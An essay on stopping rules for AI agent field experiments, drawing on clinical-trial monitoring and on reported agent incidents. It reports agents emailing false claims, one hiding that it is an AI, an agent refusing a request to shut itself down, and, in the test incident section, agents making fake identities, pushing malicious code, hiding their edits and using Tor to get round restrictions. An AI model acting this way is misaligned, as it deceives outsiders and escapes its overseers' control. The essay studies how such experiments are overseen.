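# Stopping rules and intervention thresholds for AI agent field experiments

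## Agent field experiments and how clinical trials are stopped early

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that besides writing text it can send email, browse the web and spend money. In an agent field experiment, researchers let an agent interact with real people and platforms for days or months and study what happens. Andon Labs, a company that has put agents in charge of small shops, and the AI Village, a public project in which several agents work side by side on goals that their hosts set, have both run such experiments. Researchers often use simulated shops and customers instead, but they also run field experiments because much of what goes wrong depends on how real people react.

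A run is one continuous deployment of an agent under one experimental plan. An outsider is anyone the run affects who did not agree to take part, such as a buyer, a supplier, a stranger who receives an unsolicited email, or the company whose platform the agent uses. Outsiders can pay for goods that never arrive, turn down other work because of a promise nobody can keep, or act on a false statement. The experimenters can also lose money and reputation, but they chose to take that risk.

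An intervention is any action by the experimenters that changes a run, such as sending the agent a corrective message or lowering its spending cap. A pause is a stronger intervention that halts the agent's outward actions until an authorised person restarts it. Ending a run is permanent. A stopping rule is a condition, written before the run, under which the experimenters must pause or end it. Trigger events are the agent's actions that count towards a stopping rule.

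In an invented example with illustrative numbers, the shop run, a small research group gives an agent an email account, a web browser, a payment account and a float of $2,000, and tells it to run an online shop at a profit for eight weeks. The agent works four hours each weekday, or 160 hours in total. It picks stock, buys from suppliers, writes the listings and answers customers. It can send outsiders up to 40 messages an hour, which allows at most 160 a day, 800 a week and 6,400 over the run. The float caps the experimenters' losses but not those of outsiders, because customers pay before they receive anything. If the agent sells 100 garden lamps at $50 each and no supplier has them, its customers lose $5,000, two and a half times the float.

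Medical researchers faced a similar problem decades ago. They were running experiments on people, the results arrived gradually, and the research team had strong reasons to continue. In *Monitoring Committees*, the opening chapter of a casebook on trial monitoring, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman argue that investigators must examine the data before a trial ends, because the chief purpose of monitoring is to protect participants from undue harm during the trial. The methods medicine developed for this are the obvious starting point for agent field experiments.

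### How a monitoring board works

A clinical trial compares groups of patients, called arms. One arm receives the new treatment and another receives a placebo or the usual care. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, starts the trial and is responsible for it. When patients may die or suffer lasting damage, the sponsor often appoints an independent monitoring board to review the data as they accumulate and advise on whether to stop the trial. In American documents, the board is called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or a data monitoring committee.

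The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how data monitoring boards should operate in its 2006 guidance to sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. Some trials have had boards since at least the early 1960s. In 1967, advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, proposed a formal committee, arguing that the people who design and run a trial may be unable to judge its interim data objectively.

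Most trials have no monitoring board. The FDA recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or major illness, and considers boards generally unnecessary in early-stage studies and studies of symptom relief. The NIH policy on data and safety monitoring (1998) requires monitoring for every trial, in proportion to the risk, and a board for any multi-site trial whose treatment could harm participants. In its *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring for Phase I and Phase II Trials* (2000), NIH began requiring investigators to provide a monitoring plan before even these small early trials start.

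The board's work begins with a charter, which either the sponsor or the board drafts and the other agrees to. The charter sets out the board's members, powers and rules, including when it meets, who may attend each part of a meeting, how it receives data, who may see those data, and how to check prospective members for conflicts of interest. Three members can be enough. Most are clinicians, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA advises sponsors to leave out the trial's own investigators, anyone with a serious financial interest in the outcome, and people with strong known views on the treatments. It also sees advantages in holding a first meeting before the trial starts, so that the board can review the protocol and agree with the sponsor on how early termination will work.

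The next step is the interim analysis, which examines the results while the trial is still running. The protocol generally sets its timing in advance, by the calendar or by the number of deaths or other outcomes so far. Preferably, a statistician who is not involved in managing the trial prepares the report, often in two parts. The open part gives only overall figures for enrollment, dropouts and data delays, and the closed part gives the outcomes for each arm.

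The meeting is divided in the same way. The sponsor and the investigators may attend the open session to answer questions and pass on news from outside the trial. They leave before the closed session, in which the board members and the statistician review unblinded data showing how each arm is doing and which treatment it received. Printed reports often use code letters for the arms in case a copy reaches the wrong person, but the FDA recommends that board members know what the letters stand for. Members who see only codes have trouble weighing risks against benefits, and the right response to a gap between two arms depends on which treatment is doing better. The sponsor is kept out because knowing the results would influence every later decision it made about the trial. If a sponsor had seen one subgroup doing badly and then stopped recruiting from it, people would suspect that the results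 were the reason.

After its closed session, the board most often recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend changes, such as a lower dose or narrower eligibility, a temporary halt to enrolment or treatment, or termination. It gives the sponsor its reasons and only as much of the data as the sponsor needs to decide. Boards are almost always advisory, so the decision is the sponsor's. The FDA writes that it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. However, a sponsor who stops a trial for safety often has a duty to inform the agency promptly.

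Boards recommend stopping a trial early for benefit, harm or futility, the same three grounds NIH gives in its 1998 policy. Benefit means that the treatment works so clearly that the other arm should have it now. Harm means that patients on the treatment are faring worse. A trial is futile when it has become unlikely to answer its question, because no effect is emerging, too few patients are enrolling or too many are not taking the treatment. The FDA wants truly compelling data before a board recommends stopping for benefit, because early estimates vary widely and a board that checks the data often enough has a substantial chance of seeing an apparently significant benefit from a useless drug. Less rigorous proof is usually sufficient for harm.

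The sponsor and the board agree on these standards before any data arrive. Repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive unless the statistical plan allows for them from the beginning. A charter dated before the data arrive also shows others that the results did not shape the rules. The board still has some discretion, and the FDA expects its members to use their judgement when the results cross a boundary but other data complicate the picture.

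The 2006 guidance remains the current one. In February 2024 the agency published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but in late July 2026 its page still described the draft as neither final nor in effect. Al-Faruque (2024), in *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*, reports that the agency revised the guidance because it believes sponsors no longer appoint boards mainly in trials of serious diseases. The draft does not change the board's main task, which the law firm King & Spalding (2024), in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, describes as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

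### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats died at a higher rate, and the drugs removed the extra beats, so doctors widely believed that the drugs saved lives, though no trial had shown it. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this belief with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial was monitored and appears in the same casebook, *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2005).

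The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. They did not aim to prove harm, and they assumed that no monitoring board would let a trial run long enough to prove it. In March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, the monitoring board tightened the significance level for benefit from 0.05 to 0.025 and added a matching boundary for harm. It labelled the harm boundary advisory because members did not want to be bound by it.

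In September 1988 the board saw its first outcome data, from 1,147 patients. There had been 3 sudden deaths among the 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among the 571 on "Drug Y". Members had decided earlier to review the results under these coded names to stay objective, and they did not break the codes. The 22 deaths were about 5 per cent of the number expected over the whole trial, which was designed to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

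The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly tallies, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the gap had widened. The board learned which arm was which in a conference call on 2 March. Members asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and check the clinics for deaths not yet in the database, then met on 16 and 17 April. By then the figures had crossed the boundary for harm. (*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial by the cardiologist Maloney (1989), dates the review to 11 April.) The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

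When only 15 per cent of the expected events had occurred, the board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide but continuing with moricizine, which had few events and a slight trend in its favour. The sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day and the principal investigators the next day. The final count, including late reports, was 63 of 755 patients on the two dropped drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports these figures as deaths, while a table in DeMets and Friedman reports them as deaths and cardiac arrests combined.

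In September 1988 the split of 3 to 19 had already crossed the boundary for harm, although nobody on the board was looking for it. But reports were missing, and a sweep of the clinics at that date would have brought the count to 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. DeMets and Friedman point out that the board would have been in an awkward position if it had stopped the trial and the evidence had then weakened. They conclude that a board needs current data from the first months. They also think it fortunate that the boundary for harm was in place before that meeting, since the investigators had seen no use for one.

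The decision also affected patients outside the trial. Maloney quotes the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people were taking encainide or flecainide when the institute announced the result. Many learned of it from newspapers and television before their doctors had any details, which angered the doctors. In the agencies' view, telling physicians first would have taken several months and might have led to deaths.

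### Where an agent run differs from a trial

Much of this applies to the shop run with little change. Its experimenters can write a charter, appoint people with no stake in the result, and decide before the first day what would make them stop. But clinical trials depend on some conditions that an agent run lacks, and rules copied unchanged from medicine would fail where those conditions matter.

Clinical trials and agent field experiments differ in consent. A trial patient has agreed to take part and may hope for a better treatment. NIH adds that investigators must tell participants about anything that bears on whether to stay in the trial, and that participants may withdraw. The shop's customers are buying a garden lamp and expect no benefit from the experiment, and a supplier who answers the agent's enquiry may not know there is an experiment to withdraw from. A trial's board can tolerate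 a side effect for the sake of a gain to the same patients. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the shop run, where outsiders bear the losses while the experimenters and the public gain knowledge about agents.

There is a serious argument against stopping early. The CAST board had to consider future patients as well as current ones, because doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs if it had stopped the trial on unconvincing evidence. An experimenter could likewise argue that the public will learn more from a failure that plays out in full than from one cut short on the second day. I give this argument some weight when the experimenters can make good the loss at once, as with a same-day refund. I give it much less when they cannot undo the harm, because the shop's customers, unlike the CAST patients, have not accepted any risk for the sake of an answer.

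The FDA requires a monitoring board only for emergency research done without patients' informed consent, so it treats missing consent as a reason for more oversight. Those patients may still benefit from the treatment, but the outsiders an agent deals with do not. The experimenters in the shop run should therefore limit harm to what a customer would tolerate from an ordinary shop, however valuable the research is to them. They do not need a rule for stopping early for benefit, because no second group is waiting for a better treatment. Stopping for futility matters even more than in medicine, because once a run can no longer answer its question, nothing justifies exposing anyone to it. The experimenters also cannot screen outsiders as investigators screen patients, so the plan should specify whom the agent may contact.

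An agent experiment usually consists of one run, with nothing to compare it to. The FDA explains the need for a comparison using a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so no single heart attack in the trial can be attributed to the drug, and only a difference between the arms shows the effect. CAST had the same problem in its introductory period, when every patient took the active drugs before randomisation. The death rate in that period looked higher than expected, but nobody could interpret it without a placebo group. When the investigators redesigned the trial for moricizine, they randomly assigned patients to drug or placebo during a two-week introductory period. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board recommended ending that part of the trial as well.

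Most agent runs, like CAST's first introductory period, have no comparison group. If 12 of the shop's customers complain about late parcels, the agent may be running the shop badly, or the couriers may be slow that month. Other events need no comparison. If the agent told a customer that a lamp was in stock and the inventory shows none, anyone who reads the log can see what happened. The FDA makes a similar distinction between heart attacks in heart patients and reactions such as acute liver failure, where a single case can point to the drug. Stopping rules for a single run should therefore rely mainly on events that a reader can trace to the agent from the records. For complaints, refunds and late parcels, the experimenters have to write down beforehand what rate they will tolerate and how they chose it, for instance from the rates at ordinary shops of the same size. A second, human-run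 shop would give a better comparison, but it would take more work and involve more outsiders in the experiment.

An experiment without arms also has nothing to unblind, so the closed session loses much of its purpose. In medicine, the shop run most resembles an early-phase study. The FDA notes that investigators in such studies often know the results as they come in, and NIH suggests that in phase I the investigator may monitor participants continuously and report often. But the FDA sees a case for an outside board even in early studies when the investigator also makes the product, because of the financial and intellectual incentives. A company that tests its own agent is in the same position.

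The agent's actions also depend on one another. In CAST, one patient's death did not make the next patient's death more likely, but in the shop run the same model writes every message, often from the same notes. If "free delivery to Canada" gets into those notes by mistake, it can appear in every reply until someone corrects it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the shop's 800 weekly messages contain a false statement. If the errors are independent, there will be about 8 a week, and between 5 and 11 in most weeks. Suppose instead that they come in batches, so that each block of 20 messages has a 1 in 100 chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The average is still 8 a week, but two weeks in three will have no errors and the rest will have at least 20.

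Because an agent's messages are not independent, a fortnight of clean messages is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe than the same number of independent messages would be. A statistical boundary that assumes independence will misjudge both the quiet weeks and the bad ones. The experimenters should also record the cause of each error, so that if the agent makes the same mistake with twenty customers, they can count one fault when judging how often it goes wrong and twenty wronged customers when judging the damage. One false statement is also a reason to search the logs at once for others like it, as the CAST board had the clinics searched for missing deaths. In the shop run, this search takes minutes.

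The medical model fits worst on speed. The CAST board was to meet twice a year, but the shop run lasts only eight weeks. The board's April meeting came 45 days after its conference call, and members used that time to check codes and chase reports. The FDA acknowledges that a short trial may be over before a board can have any effect. It suggests special arrangements for convening the board quickly, or planned pauses for the board to review the data before the next group of patients enrols. Both would suit the shop run. For example, a board could review the data each weekend before the agent starts another week.

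Neither is fast enough by itself. An agent that starts offering a non-existent discount at ten in the morning can tell 40 people about it by eleven and 160 by the end of its working day. Somebody on duty must therefore be able to pause the run without consulting a board, and software has to enforce the limits that cannot wait for a person, such as a cap on spending. For actions that could do the most harm, the experimenters can add an approval step, where a human must agree before the action takes effect. The board still decides questions that need more thought, such as whether to restart a paused run.

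Experimenters can pause a run on slight evidence because a mistaken pause does little harm. If they pause the shop over a message that turns out to be true, some customers wait a few hours for a reply. Ending a run by mistake does more harm, since the experiment may no longer answer its question after weeks of work, so the experimenters can reasonably ask for firmer evidence first. If the CAST board had ended its trial on a false alarm, the question of whether the drugs killed people might have stayed open for years.

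## How experimenters have intervened so far

Experimenters have seldom paused their agents, although pausing takes little effort. In the cases they have made public, they rewrote an agent's instructions after complaints, had a person check individual purchases and emails, or, once, shut down every run within an hour. Sage, the non-profit that runs the AI Village, and Andon Labs have described how they work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has described a test in which agents targeted strangers on the internet.

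### The AI Village

Sage has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It gives each agent a computer with internet access and an email account, and it usually sets the group a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event or selling merchandise. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the hosts strongly avoid intervening because they want to observe how the agents act autonomously. The agents work 20 hours a week, and in that time the hosts typically send one message to set the goal and one to four to steer the agents.

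Binksmith, who helped create the project, lists a few exceptions. The hosts pause the Village to fix technical faults, and they occasionally message agents that are understandably confused about their set-up. They sometimes step in when agents stray far from the goal, but often they let the agents continue, to see how far they will go. In rare cases they have retired an agent that could not use the system or kept disrupting the others. All of these exceptions protect the experiment, and none concerns an agent that misleads or bothers an outsider.

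The hosts had practical reasons for holding back. Between April and August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The hosts closed the chat once the agents could manage alone, so that each agent's strategy would be its own.

In autumn 2025 the agents emailed strangers while working on two goals, which were to reduce global poverty as much as they could and to create a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four agents, all running on versions of Anthropic's Claude, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, or roughly 30 each working day. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

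Many of the false claims grew out of one misreading. An agent had built an online tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the others helped to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it declined twice, through two representatives. One agent then told the rest that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over tens of emails, the agents turned this into claims that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. One agent kept sending the false version even though its notes recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation. In the emails about the puzzle game, most of the agents kept to the facts for the first five to ten, then began inventing testimonials and user numbers without any such misreading to prompt them.

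Tekofsky mentions no attempt to stop the agents during the two weeks. The agents were copying the claim from one another, so anyone who had compared the first email citing Heifer with Heifer's own reply could have prevented most of the later ones. Only a few dozen emails were delivered, but that number understates how badly the agents behaved, since the others failed to arrive only because the agents guessed the addresses wrong.

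By December that accidental protection was gone. The hosts gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness on Christmas Day, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 began thanking well-known programmers by email. Willison (2025) reconstructs the sequence from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, at 10:43. It had found Pike's real email address in the public record of a code change. Another agent sent a thank-you note to the Carpentries, an educational non-profit.

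Pike responded with a furious public post. The email had taken his time and attention without his consent, though it made no false promise and cost him no money. The agent logged that it had typed Pike's address, then sent the email six minutes later. Someone following the log with the power to pause the run could have stopped the email.

Willison published his article the next day and added a reply from Binksmith. The hosts had changed the agents' prompt, their standing instructions, to forbid unsolicited email, and had sent the agents a message saying the same. Binksmith conceded that they probably should have done this when the agents started emailing organisations during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but the recipients had reacted worse than the hosts expected.

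Sage published Tekofsky's account of the false emails on 21 November, nearly five weeks before the Christmas Day emails. The hosts already knew that their agents had sent false claims to charities and journalists, but they changed the rules only after a famous engineer complained about a polite and accurate email. If they had set a rule in advance, such as stopping all outreach after three false claims to outsiders, they would have acted in the autumn.

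Willison argues that agents will make mistakes, and that the fault lay in letting them email strangers without human review. He first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead of changing the prompt. He then realised that an agent with an open web browser could register a free account elsewhere, so the hosts had to tell it not to send email in any case. But an instruction works only while the agent follows it, so the hosts still need some way to see what it sends.

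Sage later introduced an approval step. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website that people use, it must submit the recipient and the text through a tool, and the hosts approve or deny the request. They approve outreach that should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated the value of their messages or did not consider it. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

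This would probably have stopped the Christmas emails, but it has gaps. The hosts tell agents to use the tool, and when they deny a request they tell the agent not to go ahead, but Binksmith describes no technical block that enforces either instruction. The criterion also covers value but not truth. A reviewer who saw only the text of an email about Heifer could have found it useful to another charity, and would have needed Heifer's replies to see that it was false.

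The exemption for replies would matter most in the shop run, where customers usually write first. If a customer asks whether a lamp is in stock and the agent wrongly answers yes, nobody has to approve the message because it is a reply.

### Andon Labs' approval steps

Andon Labs has put people between its agents and the outside world from early on. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents running on six models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took requests from more than 500 users over Slack. Total sales came to just over $14,000. A person had to take the final step in each purchase.

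That step stopped one fraud. The agents could see only a Slack user's name, so someone created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order. In another case, a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked for new language-processing algorithms. The agent, acting for a snack business, emailed a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to ask about licences. The email failed human review and did not reach MIT.

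In both cases the mistake stayed inside the company. However, Andon Labs selected these examples and does not report how many emails its staff reviewed or how many bad ones they let through. The cases show that a person can catch such errors, but not how reliably.

Requiring approval at the point of purchase also protects the experimenters' money better than it protects customers. The person who asked for a $5 MacBook was trying to trick the agent and lost nothing when the order failed. In the shop run, where customers pay first, approval would have to come earlier to protect them, when the agent lists an item or promises a delivery date.

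Approval steps also need someone on duty. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and customers once had to wait for their money because its team did not respond. After more than 30 minutes without an answer, the agent acting as chief executive was filling its notes with messages about a "nuclear payment" crisis and creating almost meaningless tasks.

Andon Labs makes small interventions much more freely than Sage does. It reports that none of its agents made a meaningful profit despite its team's regular intervention, and that reminding an agent of its profit goal often brought it back on course. When an agent kept insisting that it had a purchasing tool that did not exist, an employee warned that the company might replace its model, monitor it closely or shut it down. The employee said the agent was missing safety and performance targets, but the *Safety Report* does not state those targets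 or what result would have led to a shutdown.

Andon Labs plans to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand manipulation, but it doesn't expect that arrangement to last. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, carries the slogan that safety from humans in the loop is "a mirage". Blooloop, a trade publication, quotes the company's prediction that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop. The plan and the prediction are consistent if approval steps are temporary. But "until we are certain" is hard to use as a rule, since the company has not published a test for deciding when it is certain enough.

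In a later test in 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time. The agent also refused a journalist's request to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. It may have been right to refuse, since a stranger should not be able to shut down someone else's shop with a message. But the experimenters need a way to halt it that does not depend on its agreement.

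### Andon Market, the café and Project Vend

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff.

The company set up one protection for staff in advance by employing them itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. The published accounts describe no equivalent for customers, suppliers or job applicants. Luna sometimes did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that this would confuse them and put off good candidates.

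Luna also made false statements. According to RetailWire, a trade publication citing an April 2026 NBC News report, Luna said the shop sold tea when it did not. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in an incident database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds false claims about signing a lease and ordering products. A machine wrote the entry from press coverage, so it is weak evidence for the details, though its account of the lease fits The Next Web's report that Andon Labs signed it. The entry mentions no response from the company, but a summary this short could easily omit one.

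Andon Labs' best-documented intervention at the shop concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

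Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and that he did not think the dismissal was one. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that humans intervene only over such decisions. But the company's staff also prompted Luna to reconsider because they thought it was managing badly, although nobody had called its leniency illegal or unethical.

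Petersson's condition protects against the worst decisions, but people can disagree about what counts as unethical, such as hiding from applicants that they are talking to an AI. The condition also applies to decisions, while much of what went wrong for outsiders was neglect. Two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June found Luna offline and the employee unable to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the agent. Payment links failed, questions went unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken. The Next Web reports no intervention by the company in those two weeks. A limit on how long a customer may wait for an answer would have caught the problem without anyone having to judge the agent's ethics.

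Losing money has not ended the experiment either. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months and that the founders still planned to run it for the full three years. The money is the company's own, so outsiders have less reason to object to that loss than to the broken mugs. The founders have not said publicly what would make them end the experiment early.

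Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) objects that suppliers and officials never agreed to take part. When Mona orders the wrong thing, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated without having seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Willison argues that a person should review any outbound action that affects other people. The purchasing step in the company's vending business would not satisfy this, because emails about an order can take up an hour of a supplier's time even if the order costs the company nothing.

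Anthropic had worked with Andon Labs on an earlier shop, Project Vend, where an agent called Claudius sold goods in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, the partners gave it a newer model and better tools for tracking customers, stock and payments, and expanded to New York and London. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

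### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could attack simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, and did not intend to run a field experiment. According to its *Incident Report*, it tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. It kept the agents in isolated virtual machines but gave them access to the live internet, and it switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Testers commonly use such settings, and AISI chose them to measure the most the models could do. It did not tell the agents to stay away from real people.

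AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

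Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Bad behaviour can therefore spread between runs as well as within them when the agents share the internet.

The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the logs within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

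The response was fast once somebody knew, but AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact, and that nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. When it was caught, the agent had spent up to three days among real people. If it had not used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the alert would have come later or not at all.

Outsiders had noticed something wrong during the runs, but the fake identities hid who was responsible. The email to Pike, by contrast, named the AI Village and gave its web address, and his complaint led almost at once to a change in the agents' instructions. When agents identify themselves and their operators, experimenters have an extra chance to hear about a problem. In the shop run, adding the name and phone number of the person on duty to each message would provide that chance with almost no effort.

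AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Those runs were partly futile from the start, and checking that the task was solvable would have ended them before they reached anyone. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the check would not have prevented every case.

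After the incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and contacted others affected. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer control over internet access, which testers must now justify each time. AISI is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Sage had the same difficulty when its agents went from inventing email addresses to finding real ones.

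### Stopping criteria published beforehand

Binksmith's description of the AI Village, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* and AISI's incident report contain no stopping rule for harm to outsiders that was written before the run. The Next Web's accounts of Andon Market and Project Vend, and Lichtenberg's account of Andon Labs' businesses, don't mention one either. The organisations running these experiments may have unpublished rules. The nearest public equivalent is Petersson's statement to the press, months after the shop opened, that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision.

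These experimenters had nothing like the CAST board's boundary for harm. They acted when something happened to catch their attention, such as an angry public post or odd network traffic.

| Case | Fixed beforehand | What the agent did | How long it went on | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, autumn 2025 | A goal and email accounts, with no review of outreach | Attempted about 300 emails, most with false claims | Two weeks | Nobody during the two weeks, on Tekofsky's account | No new rule until after Christmas |
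| AI Village, 25 December 2025 | A goal, and a notice in the email that the sender was an AI | Sent unsolicited thank-you emails | Three programmers within half an hour | Sage, after public complaints | A ban on unsolicited email, later an approval tool |
| Andon Labs' vending machines, 2025 | A human purchase step and human review of email | Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 and wrote to MIT | Until the approval step | Andon Labs staff | The company kept people in high-stakes actions |
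| Andon Market, 2026 | Staff employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay | Made false statements and ignored its own attendance policy | Months, for the attendance policy | Andon Labs staff, who prompted the agent and reviewed its advice | One dismissal, while the shop stayed open |
| Project Vend | No stopping rule in The Next Web's account | Lost money and claimed to be human | The first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A newer model and better tools |
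| AISI's cyber tests, July 2026 | Isolated machines, open internet and no cyber filters | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security and evaluation teams | All runs ended, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring to follow |

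## Defining and grading lies, unkeepable promises and lost money

Andon Labs' condition for intervening at its San Francisco shop is an illegal or unethical decision. This is too vague for a stopping rule, which has to name events that two people reading the same log separately would count the same way.

Clinical trials also need consistent grading, so that side effects reported by doctors in different hospitals can be combined. The Division of AIDS, a part of NIH that oversees more than 300 trials, explains in its *Table for Grading the Severity of Adult and Pediatric Adverse Events* (2017) that inconsistent grading can distort a trial's safety results and so endanger participants and future patients.

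### How trials classify harm

Doctors in a trial record every adverse event, meaning any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that appears during treatment, and judge separately whether the treatment caused it. If they recorded only the events they blamed on the drug, they would leave out any that nobody had yet connected with it.

They also grade how severe each event is. Cancer researchers use the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), which has five grades. Grade 1 is mild and needs no treatment. Grade 2 calls for minor treatment or limits activities such as shopping. Grade 3 calls for hospital care or leaves patients unable to wash or dress themselves. Grade 4 threatens life, and grade 5 is death. The list gives numerical thresholds for events that doctors can measure. Anaemia is grade 2 when haemoglobin is between 8 and 10 grams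 per decilitre, and grade 3 below 8. Meeting any one of the conditions listed for a grade is enough, so an anaemic patient who needs a transfusion is at grade 3 even with a reading of 8.5.

The Division of AIDS also says to choose the higher grade when an event could fall into either of two. For events missing from its list, it provides a general scale based on how much the symptoms interfere with ordinary life. It asks doctors to report one underlying diagnosis where they can. For example, a doctor would report itching, a swollen face and trouble breathing as one acute allergic reaction, and list the symptoms in the same report with grades no higher than the reaction's.

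An agent's errors should be graded by their consequences for outsiders, regardless of how strange or blatant they are. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) makes a similar distinction between severity and seriousness. A severe headache may matter little medically, while an event is serious if it leads to death, hospitalization, lasting disability or a similar outcome. When the agent Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, the claim was bizarre but did little damage. A wrong digit in a lamp's voltage is a less striking mistake, but it could start a fire.

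Trial sponsors also judge whether an event was expected. The FDA has them compare it with a document, usually the investigator's brochure, that sets out what the company knows about the drug. An event missing from the document counts as unexpected, even if someone might have predicted it from the drug's chemistry. Experimenters can do the same by listing, before the run, the errors they expect from the agent and roughly how often they expect each one. If the shop's agent starts offering customers loans and nothing like that is on the list, someone should look at it that day, even if nobody has lost anything.

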